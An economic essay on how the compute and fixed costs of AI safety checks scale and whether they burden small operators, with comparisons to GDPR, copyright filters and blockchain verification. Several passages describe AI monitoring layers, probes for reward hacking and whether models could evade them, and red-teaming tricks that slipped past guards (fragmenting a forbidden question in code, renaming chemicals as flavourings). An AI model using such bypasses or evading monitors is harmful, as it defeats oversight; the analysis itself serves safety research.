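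Activation-reading checks vary widely in how much compute they need. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the compute a linear probe needs, but roughly quadruples the model's own compute per token, because each layer connects nearly every activation to every other. A probe's share of the total compute should therefore shrink as models get wider. Each new model needs a new probe, but the probe only has to be trained once.

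Checks that translate a model's activations into text scale differently, because a bigger model needs a bigger translator. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in writing and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both begin as copies of the model under study, so each token of a description takes about as much compute as a token of the model's own output. Assuming a description is 100 tokens long, describing one activation for every thousand tokens of output would add about 10 percent to the compute. Describing one for every token would take a hundred times as much compute as the model itself.

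Probes would be the obvious way to save compute if they could do the same job. The round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that the probe systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind target misuse by people. Those systems don't settle whether training could teach a misaligned model to evade a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) begins to address misbehaviour by the model itself, with probes that detect when an agent games the scoring of its task. But this is only one kind of misbehaviour, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

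OpenAI monitors its own agents with some methods that use little compute and others that use a lot. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, a response by people. The probes may continue to need little compute as models grow, but the reviewer and the investigators have to understand what a frontier agent was doing, so they will probably have to improve along with it.

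### How fast is the price falling?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of a fixed level of performance. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, with price data from April 2024 to October 2025. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. They then fitted an equation of this form:

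log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a value of −1.61 would mean the price falls to a fifth of its previous level each year.

Among models with the best combinations of price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of 2. The evidence is good for science and mathematics but weak for software, where the margin of error is wide enough to include the possibility of no progress.

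The reduction combines better hardware, better methods and competition among sellers, and not everyone who runs a model benefits from all three. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose sellers can charge little above cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year. A hobbyist who keeps the same graphics card gets roughly this part, because competition lowers only the price of renting and better hardware helps only those who buy it.

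Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance, by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of science scores and only 1.7 for those in the lowest. The tenfold figure may therefore overstate the decline for guard models, many of which are small and so have less room to shrink. However, the study did not cover guard models, and graduate science scores are a poor measure of how well a model spots jailbreaks.

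Despite the falling prices, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. An exchange between Toby Ord and the research group Epoch AI also centres on this difference between the price of a fixed level of performance and the price of the newest level.

Ord argues that inference costs are a lasting burden because a company cannot spread them over more users, as it can with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his reasoning before replying to it. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so each gain makes every use of the model more expensive.

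Ord adds that this training uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference raised a mathematics score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the slope for training is about half as steep, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times (100 × 100) more training.

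Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

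Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000 figure, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and because better training methods can steepen the curve. It acknowledges weak points in its own case. Small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may be exaggerated. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as good general agents. Brittleness would be a particular problem in a safety check, because attackers look for unusual inputs that make it fail.

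Ord and Epoch AI's positions are compatible on the main question. Ord's cost figures come from models that were the best available at release, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability after it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues' data fit both, since a given score got cheaper to reach but the newest models did not get cheaper to use. Whether safety checks get cheaper depends on whether they are more like reaching a fixed level of ability or using the newest models.

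### Absolute cost and overhead

To illustrate the difference, suppose the newest model costs $10 per thousand answers and its reviewer costs $4, an overhead of 40 percent. Suppose also that the price of any fixed level of ability falls fivefold each year, while each year's newest model still costs $10. The fivefold rate is the lower end of the measured range, and the other numbers are invented.

| What the operator does | Now | After one year | After two years |
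|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps today's model and today's reviewer | $10 + $4 (40%) | $2 + $0.80 (40%) | $0.40 + $0.16 (40%) |
| Always runs the newest model; today's reviewer is good enough | $10 + $4 (40%) | $10 + $0.80 (8%) | $10 + $0.16 (1.6%) |
| Always runs the newest model; the reviewer must grow in step | $10 + $4 (40%) | $10 + $4 (40%) | $10 + $4 (40%) |

After two years, the operators in the first and last rows have the same percentage overhead, but one pays 25 times as much for checking as the other. If a checker has to match its model, falling prices make any given model and checker cheaper without changing the percentage overhead. If a fixed checker is enough, that percentage shrinks as the operator moves to newer models.

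Two complications make the middle row less favourable. A reviewer has to read what the newer model writes, and outputs are getting longer. If their length doubled each year (again an assumption), the reviewer's cost would fall to $0.64 after two years instead of $0.16, for an overhead of 6.4 percent. And if the reviewer were a small model whose price fell by a factor of only 1.7 each year, it would still cost about $1.38. For the operator in the first row, that would be more than three times the cost of the model, even though both had become cheaper.

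### How long would a small operator have to wait?

Consider an operator whose budget has just become large enough to run a certain model without a check. To afford the check as well, the operator must wait until prices have fallen by a factor of 1 + overhead. If prices fall by a factor r each year, then

waiting time in years = ln(1 + overhead) / ln(r)

The table applies this formula to the measured rates for good models (5), for better methods alone (3) and for the weakest models (1.7).

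| Overhead | Prices fall 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days | 1 week |
| 40% | 2.5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10,000% | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 8.7 years |

The calculation assumes that the overhead stays constant, that the price trends continue and that operators can buy compute in any quantity. The last assumption is true of rented machines but not of graphics cards.

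Probes, word-based filters and guard models for a fixed kind of harm belong near the top of the table. A request for help with a known chemical weapon looks much the same whichever model receives it, so the check need not grow as fast as the model. It still has to grow, because attackers buy compute at the same falling prices, and in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments attacks generally worked more often as attackers spent more. A reasoning check that costs as much as the model it guards would become affordable to a small operator within months, or in a little over a year at the slowest rate.

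The checks most likely to stay expensive are those that look for misbehaviour by the newest agents, such as capable reviewers, investigative agents and translators that grow with the model. Waiting does not help an operator who insists on the newest model, as the last row of the worked example shows. An operator who accepts an older model can eventually get both the model and its matching check for a fraction of the original price. At overheads of 40 to 100 percent, a matched check would keep small operators a few months further behind the frontier. If safety required translating every step of a model's internal activity, the gap would be years.

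## When does the cost of checking favour large operators?

A check whose cost rises in proportion to use adds the same percentage to every operator's bill. Large and small operators can raise their prices by the same fraction, so neither gains an advantage. A high price per answer therefore does not by itself support the second claim in the chain, that the cost of checking weighs more on small operators. That claim also requires each check to cost small operators more than large ones.

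### Fixed costs and costs per query

The average cost of a safeguard is

average cost per query = F/Q + v

where F is the fixed cost for a year, Q is the number of queries in that year, and v is the cost of checking one more query. The overhead figures in earlier sections describe v. Only F/Q depends on the operator's size.

The table shows this calculation for two operators. All the numbers are assumed. Running the model costs $10 per thousand answers, the large operator handles 1 billion queries a year and the small one 1 million. Percentages are relative to the cost of running the model.

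| Fixed cost per year (F) | v, per thousand queries | Large operator's average, per thousand | Small operator's average, per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $4 | $4 (40%) | $4 (40%) |
| $200,000 | $4 | $4.20 (42%) | $204 (2,040%) |
| $200,000 | $0.10 | $0.30 (3%) | $200.10 (2,001%) |
| none | $0.10 | $0.10 (1%) | $0.10 (1%) |

With a fixed cost of $200,000, the small operator pays $199.80 more per thousand queries than the large one, whatever the value of v. Subtracting one average from the other removes v altogether:

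gap = F × (1/Q of the small operator − 1/Q of the large operator)

Cheaper computation does not narrow this gap. When v falls from $4 to $0.10, the large operator's checking costs fall by 93 percent and the small operator's by 2 percent.

Probes and cascades have a low cost per query (v) but a high fixed cost (F), because somebody has to train and test them. A reasoning check such as gpt-oss-safeguard has a high v and a low F. If a ready-made reasoning check costs $4 per thousand queries and an operator's own classifier costs $0.10 per thousand plus $200,000 a year, the classifier is cheaper only above about 51 million queries a year. The small operator, with 1 million queries a year, would spend $4,000 on the reasoning check and just over $200,000 on the classifier, so the check that needs more compute would suit it better.

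The bottom row of the table shows the case where somebody else pays the fixed cost. When a developer publishes a trained guard model, everyone who downloads it gets a low v with almost no F, apart from setting it up and testing it on their own traffic.

### What makes checking cheaper at scale

An F of $200,000 would be modest for a safeguard against weapons misuse. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's probe-based system would alone cost about $174,000. Someone must also write the policy, which for chemical weapons requires knowledge of chemistry. Labelled data may be getting cheaper, since language models can write and score the examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger guard model, and found that labels from their ordinary synthetic data worked about as well.

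Part of F recurs whenever attackers learn something new. Red-teamers got past Anthropic's older pair of guards by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments and scattering them through computer code, and the model then reassembled the question. Others told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so a guard that checked only the answer missed them. Anthropic had to change the design and test it again. A large operator can spread the cost of each repair over a billion queries.

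Operators have to buy graphics cards whole. If an operator's cards are already full, the number of extra cards it needs is its current number multiplied by the overhead, rounded up. At an overhead of 10 percent, an operator with 1,000 cards buys 100 more, while an operator with one card has to buy a second and doubles its hardware. At 1 percent, the large operator buys only 10, but the small one still buys a whole card. For example, the cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues needed an additional card to keep its slowdown to 0.6 percent. Having to buy whole cards can also help a small operator, because its card may have unused memory. If a guard model fits there, running it adds only the cost of electricity and some delay.

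That second card would spend most of its time idle. Suppose it costs $1 an hour and can check 10,000 answers an hour. Checking a thousand answers then costs 12.5 cents if the card is busy 80 percent of the time, but $5 if it is busy 2 percent of the time. The main model's card may be just as idle. If so, the total bill is higher, but the check's share of it doesn't change.

Large operators have proportionally less idle capacity because the ups and downs in demand from many users partly cancel out. If requests arrive independently, an operator with an average of N requests in progress needs room for roughly N + 2√N to handle most busy moments. An operator averaging 25 requests therefore needs room for 35, or 40 percent above its average, while one averaging 10,000 needs room for 10,200, or 2 percent above.

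A cascade increases the small operator's disadvantage. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the guard model. At that rate, an operator with 25 requests in progress would send the guard model between one and two at a time on average, but would need capacity for about four. An operator with 10,000 in progress would send it 550 on average and need capacity for about 600. The cascade saves the small operator a lot of computation, but the operator still has to keep the guard model in memory all the time.

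Very large buyers may also pay less for identical compute, which would lower v for them. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a study of European firms, mentions that cloud providers negotiate individual prices with such buyers.

By contrast, a company's access to activations depends on whether it runs the model, not on the company's size. A bank with millions of customers that calls a hosted model over an interface has to run a separate guard model on everything or rely on whatever the host provides. At the escalation rate in Anthropic's production test, sending everything to the guard takes about 18 times as much guard compute as screening with a probe first. A host could sell its customers access to some of the activations, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe worked best when it read every layer. The advantage goes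 to hosts, including very small ones. It would centralize verification only if most people used models through a few hosts.

### Does costly safety handicap the careful?

Careful operators of any size also face the earlier worry that rivals who skip expensive checks can undercut them. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one.

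*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models the trade-off formally. Competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Because the model assumes that the two conflict, it can be used to explore the consequences of that conflict but not to show how strong it is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

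Customers may instead encourage spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. The firms bear some of the cost when the AI model is unsafe, so they are willing to pay more for a safer one, and the provider can recover its spending on safety through higher fees. In the paper's analysis, competition among the firms generally increases investment in safety. This result depends on the firms bearing the cost of failures, so it is least plausible when the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of fake intimate images, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses as an example of market failure. The paper also leaves differences between firms for future work, so it provides little evidence on how large firms compare with small ones.

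Whether the cost of checking hurts careful operators or small ones depends largely on enforcement. If nobody enforces checks, small operators can avoid F by skipping them, and any operator that pays for checks is at a disadvantage. If a regulator enforces checks on everyone, careless operators can no longer undercut careful ones, but small operators have to pay F. Enforcing checks only on large operators would protect small ones, but it would let careless small operators undercut everyone else.

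### Spending heavily on a few actions

One reply to the undercutting argument is to spend heavily only where the danger is greatest, as Ozzie Gooen proposes in the 2026 essay *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. The added cost is

added cost = f × (m − 1)

where f is the fraction of normal compute spent on the treated actions and m is the multiplier. With f = 0.001 and m = 100, the values in Gooen's example, the added cost is 9.9 percent. At f = 1 percent it would be 99 percent.

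Here f must be a share of compute, which can differ from a share of actions because a risky action, such as moving a company's main database, may be long. If the riskiest 0.1 percent of actions each used ten times as much compute as an ordinary action, treating them would roughly double the total compute.

Gooen suggests two ways to separate the risky actions from the rest. Operators can learn to recognise critical tasks, such as developing a frontier model. They can also reorganise work so that only a few steps involve dangerous powers, much as a company gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send them requests. Reorganising looks more dependable, because a system without the password can't make the payment even if a classifier misses the danger. But it works only where somebody can separate those steps from the rest in advance.

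Anthropic's production test gives some idea of how hard it is to recognise important business tasks, although it concerned requests about weapons. The probe escalated 5.5 percent of traffic and the complete system refused 0.05 percent, so the guard model examined about 110 exchanges for every one refused. If the second stage had cost 100 times as much as an answer, checking 5.5 percent of traffic would have added about 545 percent to the bill. Anthropic's second stage was cheap enough to avoid this. An operator could keep that stage and send only the 0.05 percent to a check costing 100 times as much as an answer, which would add about 5 percent. Gooen's figure of 0.1 percent is therefore achievable, but only after two rounds of sorting.

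The system can also stop only the dangerous actions that the sorter catches. If the sorter catches 90 percent of dangerous actions and the expensive treatment stops 99 percent of those, the system stops 89.1 percent. Improving the treatment to 99.9 percent raises the total only to 89.9 percent. Past a certain point, extra money is better spent on the sorter, which has to stay cheap because it runs on all traffic.

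Risk would be harder to deal with if it were spread thinly across many actions. Treating the riskiest 0.1 percent of actions would address 90 percent of the danger if it were concentrated there, but only a thousandth if every action were equally dangerous. Gooen expects a few tasks to carry most of the danger, which seems right for accidents with databases and bank accounts. Deliberate attackers, however, have a reason to spread the danger out, as the red-teamers did when they broke a forbidden question into fragments. A sorter that scores each fragment separately would miss the question, so it has to score the whole exchange.

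Using expensive checks only on selected cases addresses the worry about careful operators better than the worry about small ones. It lowers the average variable cost, v, but the sorter that selects the cases adds to the fixed cost, F. Capacity for a check that an operator needs only once a day is also especially hard to keep in use.

### Who decides which actions count?

Somebody has to decide which actions get the compute-intensive checks. Gooen imagines that certain decisions in AI development might be reserved for vetted agents, perhaps approved by a government, and concedes that "there are ways this goes poorly". One is that a few suppliers could end up running the most consequential 0.1 percent of actions while thousands of operators run the rest, in which case a count of operators or queries would show almost no concentration.

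An operator that pays 100 times as much for each listed action also has a financial interest in a short list, while a company that sells vetted agents profits from a long one. Extending the list from 0.1 to 1 percent of compute would raise the added cost from about 10 to about 100 percent. Control stays dispersed if customers decide for themselves when a task matters enough to pay more for a reliable agent, but they have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers. A public body could take strangers into account, but this would centralize the rules. Leaving the decision to the largest laboratories would also centralize the rules, without a public body's responsibility to the public.

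### What data protection law did to small firms

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* repeats the common claim that the cost of complying with regulation can reinforce concentration, but doesn't measure the effect. No comparable measurements exist for AI checks, so the evidence has to come from other mandates. The one economists have studied most is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that companies with larger EU revenues will generally pay the fixed costs of complying with EU rules more readily.

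Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers.

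To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. It rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, equivalent to going from a market of 68 equal suppliers to one of 58. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, and concentration among all other suppliers fell by 6 percent. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9 percent of cases.

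The change did not last in most of the market. By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its original level, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues treat the later figures with caution because use of such suppliers had been growing anyway. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Concentration may therefore have fallen because small suppliers adapted, or because websites stopped worrying about the law.

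Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large suppliers because they expect a better product or better compliance, and so less legal risk. The F/Q + v model does not include this mechanism, but AI customers could do the same. A hospital that fears liability might buy from the best-known AI laboratory even if a small host runs an equally good check at the same cost.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies around the world by how much they sold to European consumers. Among technology firms, greater exposure to the GDPR went with a 2.1 percent fall in profits and no change in sales. Non-recurring expenses rose while ordinary operating expenses did not, and the effect on profits was no longer statistically detectable from 2019. This pattern is consistent with a fixed cost that firms pay mainly once. The fixed cost of an AI check,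 F, is likely to last longer, because attackers keep adapting and developers keep releasing new models.

Frey and Presidente also found that the effect was about 2 percentage points larger for small firms when they measured size by number of employees, but they found no difference when they measured it by sales. Their data contain too few small firms to settle the matter. Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* similarly found, using European and American data, that small and medium-sized European firms that relied heavily on data had the worst changes in profits in the GDPR's first year.

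Demirer and colleagues' findings most directly challenge the idea of a uniform v. Using seven years of records from a large cloud provider, they treated the law as a percentage added to the price of storing data, the same form as a check's overhead. They estimated that percentage from how much European firms cut their storage relative to computation, compared with similar American firms. It averaged 22 percent, but was 28.6 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest. These figures cover variable costs and exclude one-off expenses such as setting up a data protection system. Small firms therefore seem to have paid more for each unit, as well as having fewer units over which to spread F. The estimate may include fear of fines as well as money spent, because it is based on firms' behaviour, not their accounts.

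The effect on firms' total costs was only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data storage is a small part of most firms' spending. The same arithmetic applies to AI checks. If inference makes up 5 percent of a law firm's costs, checks that make inference 40 percent more expensive add 2 percent to the firm's total costs. For a company that mainly hosts models, with inference at 70 percent of its costs, the same checks add 28 percent. Small hosts are therefore more exposed to costly checks than small businesses that only use AI.

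*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several of these studies and calls the heavier burden on small firms the robust finding. Different data and methods support the direction of this effect, but its size and duration are much less certain. The GDPR also resembles AI checks only in part, since its duties are largely record-keeping, legal work and data security. It is a reasonable guide to F and to customers' fear of liability, but a poor one to the compute a check uses on each query.

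### What upload filters cost

Copyright filters are technically closer to AI checks because they are programs that examine everything users upload. YouTube's filter, Content ID, compares uploads with material that rights holders have registered. *YouTube's approach to copyright* (Pancini, 2021) puts its development cost at more than $100 million. SoundCloud, a smaller music service, reportedly spent over €5 million on its own filter and still needed seven full-time employees. The SoundCloud figures come from Project DISCO's *The Real Cost of Filtering Technology*, an industry association's blog post against mandatory filtering, which quotes them from another campaign.

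Smaller sites could rent a filter from a specialist such as Audible Magic. Techdirt's *There Was Heavy Tech Lobbying On Article 13* cites a 2017 academic paper in which a medium-sized file host reported paying $10,000 to $12,000 a month in 2011, before negotiating a lower rate. A mid-sized streaming company told Techdirt that Audible Magic had quoted it $30,000 to $60,000 a month. Andrus Ansip, a European commissioner, had defended the filters as costing "400, 500 bucks" for 10,000 songs. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because at Ansip's price of 4 to 5 cents a song, $10,000 a month would pay for 200,000 to 250,000 songs, which a busy site might well receive.

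Renting a filter spared smaller sites most of the fixed cost. At $10,000 to $12,000 a month, a year's rent was little more than a thousandth of what YouTube spent on development. But renting left the sites dependent on a supplier that did not publish its prices. These reports come from a few companies, mostly relayed by opponents of the law, and do not show how many sites closed or were sold because of filtering.

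AI checks may be easier on small operators than copyright filters in one respect. A copyright filter needs a large library of registered works, whereas a guard model stores what it has learned in its parameters, and anyone can download an open guard model. But AI checks may be harder for small operators to fund. Content ID brings in revenue because rights holders who claim a video leave it up more than 95 percent of the time and take a share of the advertising money, whereas blocking a question about nerve gas earns nothing.

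Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive made large sharing sites liable for what users upload. It sets lighter rules for services that have been available in the EU for less than three years and have an annual turnover below €10 million. These services must try to obtain licences and must remove works when notified, but they don't have to keep removed works from reappearing unless they exceed 5 million visitors a month. A small commercial service loses the lighter rules after three years, even if it has not grown.

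The effects of the exemption are still unclear. A European Commission staff document on this lighter regime relies on consultations with governments and interested parties, and leaves the overall impact of Article 17 to a later review. The Commission began gathering views for that review in May 2026 (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026).

Even a successful copyright exemption would be an uncertain precedent for AI. The damage from an unlicensed song depends roughly on how many people hear it, so a site with few visitors can do little harm, but an AI model with a single user could still help that user build a weapon.

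## What happened in blockchains when checking became expensive?

Renting a copyright filter left small websites dependent on its supplier. Blockchain designers have worried about a similar dependence for years. A blockchain is a public record of transactions, and many computers, called nodes, keep copies of it. New transactions arrive in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, a node checks that each new block is correctly built and reruns every transaction in it to confirm the results (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*). On some blockchains, miners compete to solve computational puzzles for the right to add a block and earn a reward. On others, validators check blocks and vote on them, and a validator's vote counts for more if it has more coins behind it (its stake). Ordinary users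 can also run nodes without mining or voting. A user's node rejects any block that breaks the rules in its software, even if nearly every miner or validator accepts it.

In *The Limits to Blockchain Scalability* (2021), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that when only a few large operators verify a blockchain, they can also set its rules. He imagines that operators with 79 percent of a network switch overnight to a new rule that creates 4.5 million extra coins for a "development fund". If almost everyone relies on nodes that the large operators run, users see only the new record, and by morning people have traded many of the new coins for other assets. If every user runs a node that checks the rules, those nodes ignore the new blocks and the operators hold coins that nobody accepts. Even if only some users check, the confusion reduces the operators' profit and may deter them from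 trying. Buterin doesn't know how many users need to check, but thinks a few hundred are too few.

### How much checking can a home computer do?

Every node in a blockchain reruns every transaction, so each node's work grows with the number of transactions. Buterin proposed limits that would let people keep running nodes on 2021 consumer hardware.

| Resource | What the hardware seems to allow | Buterin's safe limit |
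|---|---|---|
| Processor | 100% of its time | 5–10% of its time |
| Storage | 10 terabytes | 512 gigabytes |
| Block size | 10 megabytes every 2–3 seconds | 1–5 megabytes every 12 seconds |

The limits for processors and storage are 10 to 20 times lower than the naive figures, and the limit for data is about 8 to 60 times lower. For the processor, one reason is that attackers can write transactions that take unusually long to check, so a node needs a margin of safety. Nodes also have other tasks, such as passing on new transactions, and people want to use their computers for other things. Finally, a node that drops off the network has to catch up while new blocks keep arriving. If checking takes a fraction u of the processor's time and the node was offline for a time T, then

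catch-up time = T × u / (1 − u)

After a minute offline, a node that normally spends 5 percent of its time on checking catches up in about 3 seconds. At 50 percent, catching up takes a minute, and at 90 percent it takes nine minutes.

Internet connections are slower in practice than advertised, other programs share them, and nodes often send and receive the same block several times. In 2019 some Ethereum nodes failed to handle test blocks of only half a megabyte. The storage limit depends more on behaviour. In 2021 an 8-terabyte drive cost about $800, but Buterin expected many people to use a centralized provider instead, because they couldn't afford the drive or couldn't be bothered. Greater capacity also means a larger database, which takes longer to search, so by his estimate a fourfold increase in capacity could make checking a block six times slower.

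These limits are an experienced designer's rules of thumb. The storage figure, for example, matches the drive in Buterin's own laptop, and he supports it with a small poll of fellow researchers. Low requirements also may not be enough, since Buterin said in 2025 that they had not led many people to run personal nodes.

### When does it pay to skip the check?

Expensive checks can also lead the miners themselves to stop checking. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. A miner earns a reward for adding a block but nothing for checking other miners' blocks, and time spent checking puts it behind in the race for the next reward. If it doesn't check, however, it may build on an invalid block, and the miners who do check will reject its work. In simplified form, skipping pays when

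c > p × L

where c is the cost of checking a block, p is the probability that the block is bad, and L is the miner's loss from accepting a bad one.

The probability p depends on whether other miners check blocks. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, imagines a miner, Charlie the Cheapskate, who skips the check while all the others do it. Bad blocks are then so rare that Charlie saves money at little risk. If everyone skipped the check, nobody would catch bad blocks and skipping would become very costly. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, add that a miner doesn't know which situation it is in.

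Alharby and colleagues estimated how much a miner could gain by skipping the checks. They timed about 324,000 Ethereum transactions and used the results to simulate miners who check and miners who don't. With blocks of the size Ethereum then used, skipping raised a miner's income by less than 2 percent. With blocks 16 times as large, which took 3.18 seconds to check, one of ten equal miners could raise its share of the rewards by 22 percent, from 10 to 12.2 percent of the total.

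Small miners gained proportionally more from skipping checks than large ones, even though the simulation gave everyone the same hardware and no fixed costs. A miner with 5 percent of the network's computing power has to check the 95 percent of blocks that others make, or 19 blocks for each of its own, while a miner with 40 percent checks only 1.5. With the larger blocks, skipping checks raised the small miner's income by more than 20 percent and the large miner's by about 14 percent.

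Alharby and colleagues tested two remedies. Checking transactions in parallel on four processors lowers c, and it cut the gain in the ten-miner example from 22 percent to about 12 percent. Deliberately inserting invalid blocks raises p, so miners who skip checks sometimes lose their reward. The results for larger blocks were a forecast that can no longer be tested on Ethereum itself, which replaced mining with validators in 2022.

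### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

In July 2015 Bitcoin was introducing a stricter rule for digital signatures. Miners signalled support in the blocks they produced, and once 95 percent of recent blocks carried the signal, upgraded miners were supposed to reject blocks of the old type. The network reached that level on 4 July. Shortly afterwards, a small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block, and other miners built on it, creating a fork (two competing versions of the record).

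Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists five more blocks on the invalid branch. F2Pool mined four of them and AntPool mined one; both were large mining pools. None contained any ordinary transactions, which is typical of miners who have not read the previous block and so don't know which transactions it already includes. About half of Bitcoin's mining power was building on blocks without reading them, and those miners had signalled that they would enforce the new rule.

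In *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, a message sent while the fork was under way, Todd (2015) explained why miners skipped the check. A miner often receives a short summary of a new block seconds or tens of seconds before it can obtain and check the whole block. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, so a miner that waited ten seconds each time would lose 1.7 percent of its working time, which mattered because profit margins were low.

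Part of that wait was for data to arrive, so the fork was only partly a case of expensive computation. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) still treats it as an example of the verifier's dilemma in practice, and the reasoning is the same whether c consists of computation or delay. The fork also shows that large operators don't necessarily check more than small ones. F2Pool and AntPool could easily have checked a block, but it was more profitable not to.

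The forks did modest damage. The first lasted less than two hours, a second the next day ran to three blocks, and miners lost somewhat more than $50,000 in rewards. Users who ran up-to-date nodes were safe because their software rejected the invalid blocks, as one would expect from Buterin's argument. Users of lightweight wallets, which do not check whole blocks, could see payments confirmed on the wrong branch. Wilcox was more worried about the future, because nobody can tell how many miners are skipping the check until those miners build on a bad block.

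### Solana's shrinking set of validators

Solana is a blockchain built for speed, and it processes far more transactions than Ethereum. If expensive checking drives out small operators, the effect should appear there. The number of Solana validators fell 69 percent, from about 2,560 in March 2023 to 795 in January 2026. Over the same period, its Nakamoto coefficient fell from 31 to 20.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of independent operators that could stop the network by acting together. On Solana this has meant the smallest k for which

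s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₖ > 1/3

where s₁ is the largest validator's share of all stake, s₂ is the second largest, and so on. A lower coefficient means more concentration at the top. Helius' *Measuring Solana’s Decentralization*, an analysis by a company that provides Solana infrastructure, warns that the true figure is probably lower than the usual one, because one operator can run several validators anonymously.

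Adding two other counts to the January 2026 figures gives a more complicated picture.

| Date | Validators | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about 2,560 | 31 |
| Around autumn 2024 | 1,414 | 19 |
| January 2026 | 795 | 20 |
| June 2026 | about 700 | 19 |

The second row comes from Helius, and the last from validators.solutions' *Solana validator network report* (2026). The sources may count slightly differently, but the whole fall in the coefficient seems to have happened by autumn 2024. Solana then lost half of its remaining validators, but the coefficient could stay almost the same because it depends only on the largest validators and those that left were mostly small.

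Besides the cost of hardware, these validators paid a fee for each vote until October 2026, because each vote was a transaction on the blockchain. In *SIMD-0326*, which proposes a new voting system called Alpenglow, Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer put the old cost at about 2 SOL per epoch. SOL is Solana's coin and an epoch lasted about two days, so voting cost roughly 365 SOL a year. Blockworks' *Solana validators commence vote on landmark Alpenglow consensus protocol* describes the result as "fixed cost, variable income", because every validator paid the same fees while its earnings depended on its stake. The fees came to 3.65 percent of stake a year for a validator with 10,000 SOL and about 0.04 percent for one with a million.

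Large validators recovered some of the money. A participant in the public discussion of the proposal pointed out that half of the fees went to the validators that produced blocks, roughly in proportion to their stake. If 1,000 validators paid 2 SOL each, that half came to 1,000 SOL per epoch. A validator with 0.2 percent of all stake received 2 SOL and broke even. By the same arithmetic, one with 3.7 percent, the largest share in June 2026, would have received 37 SOL.

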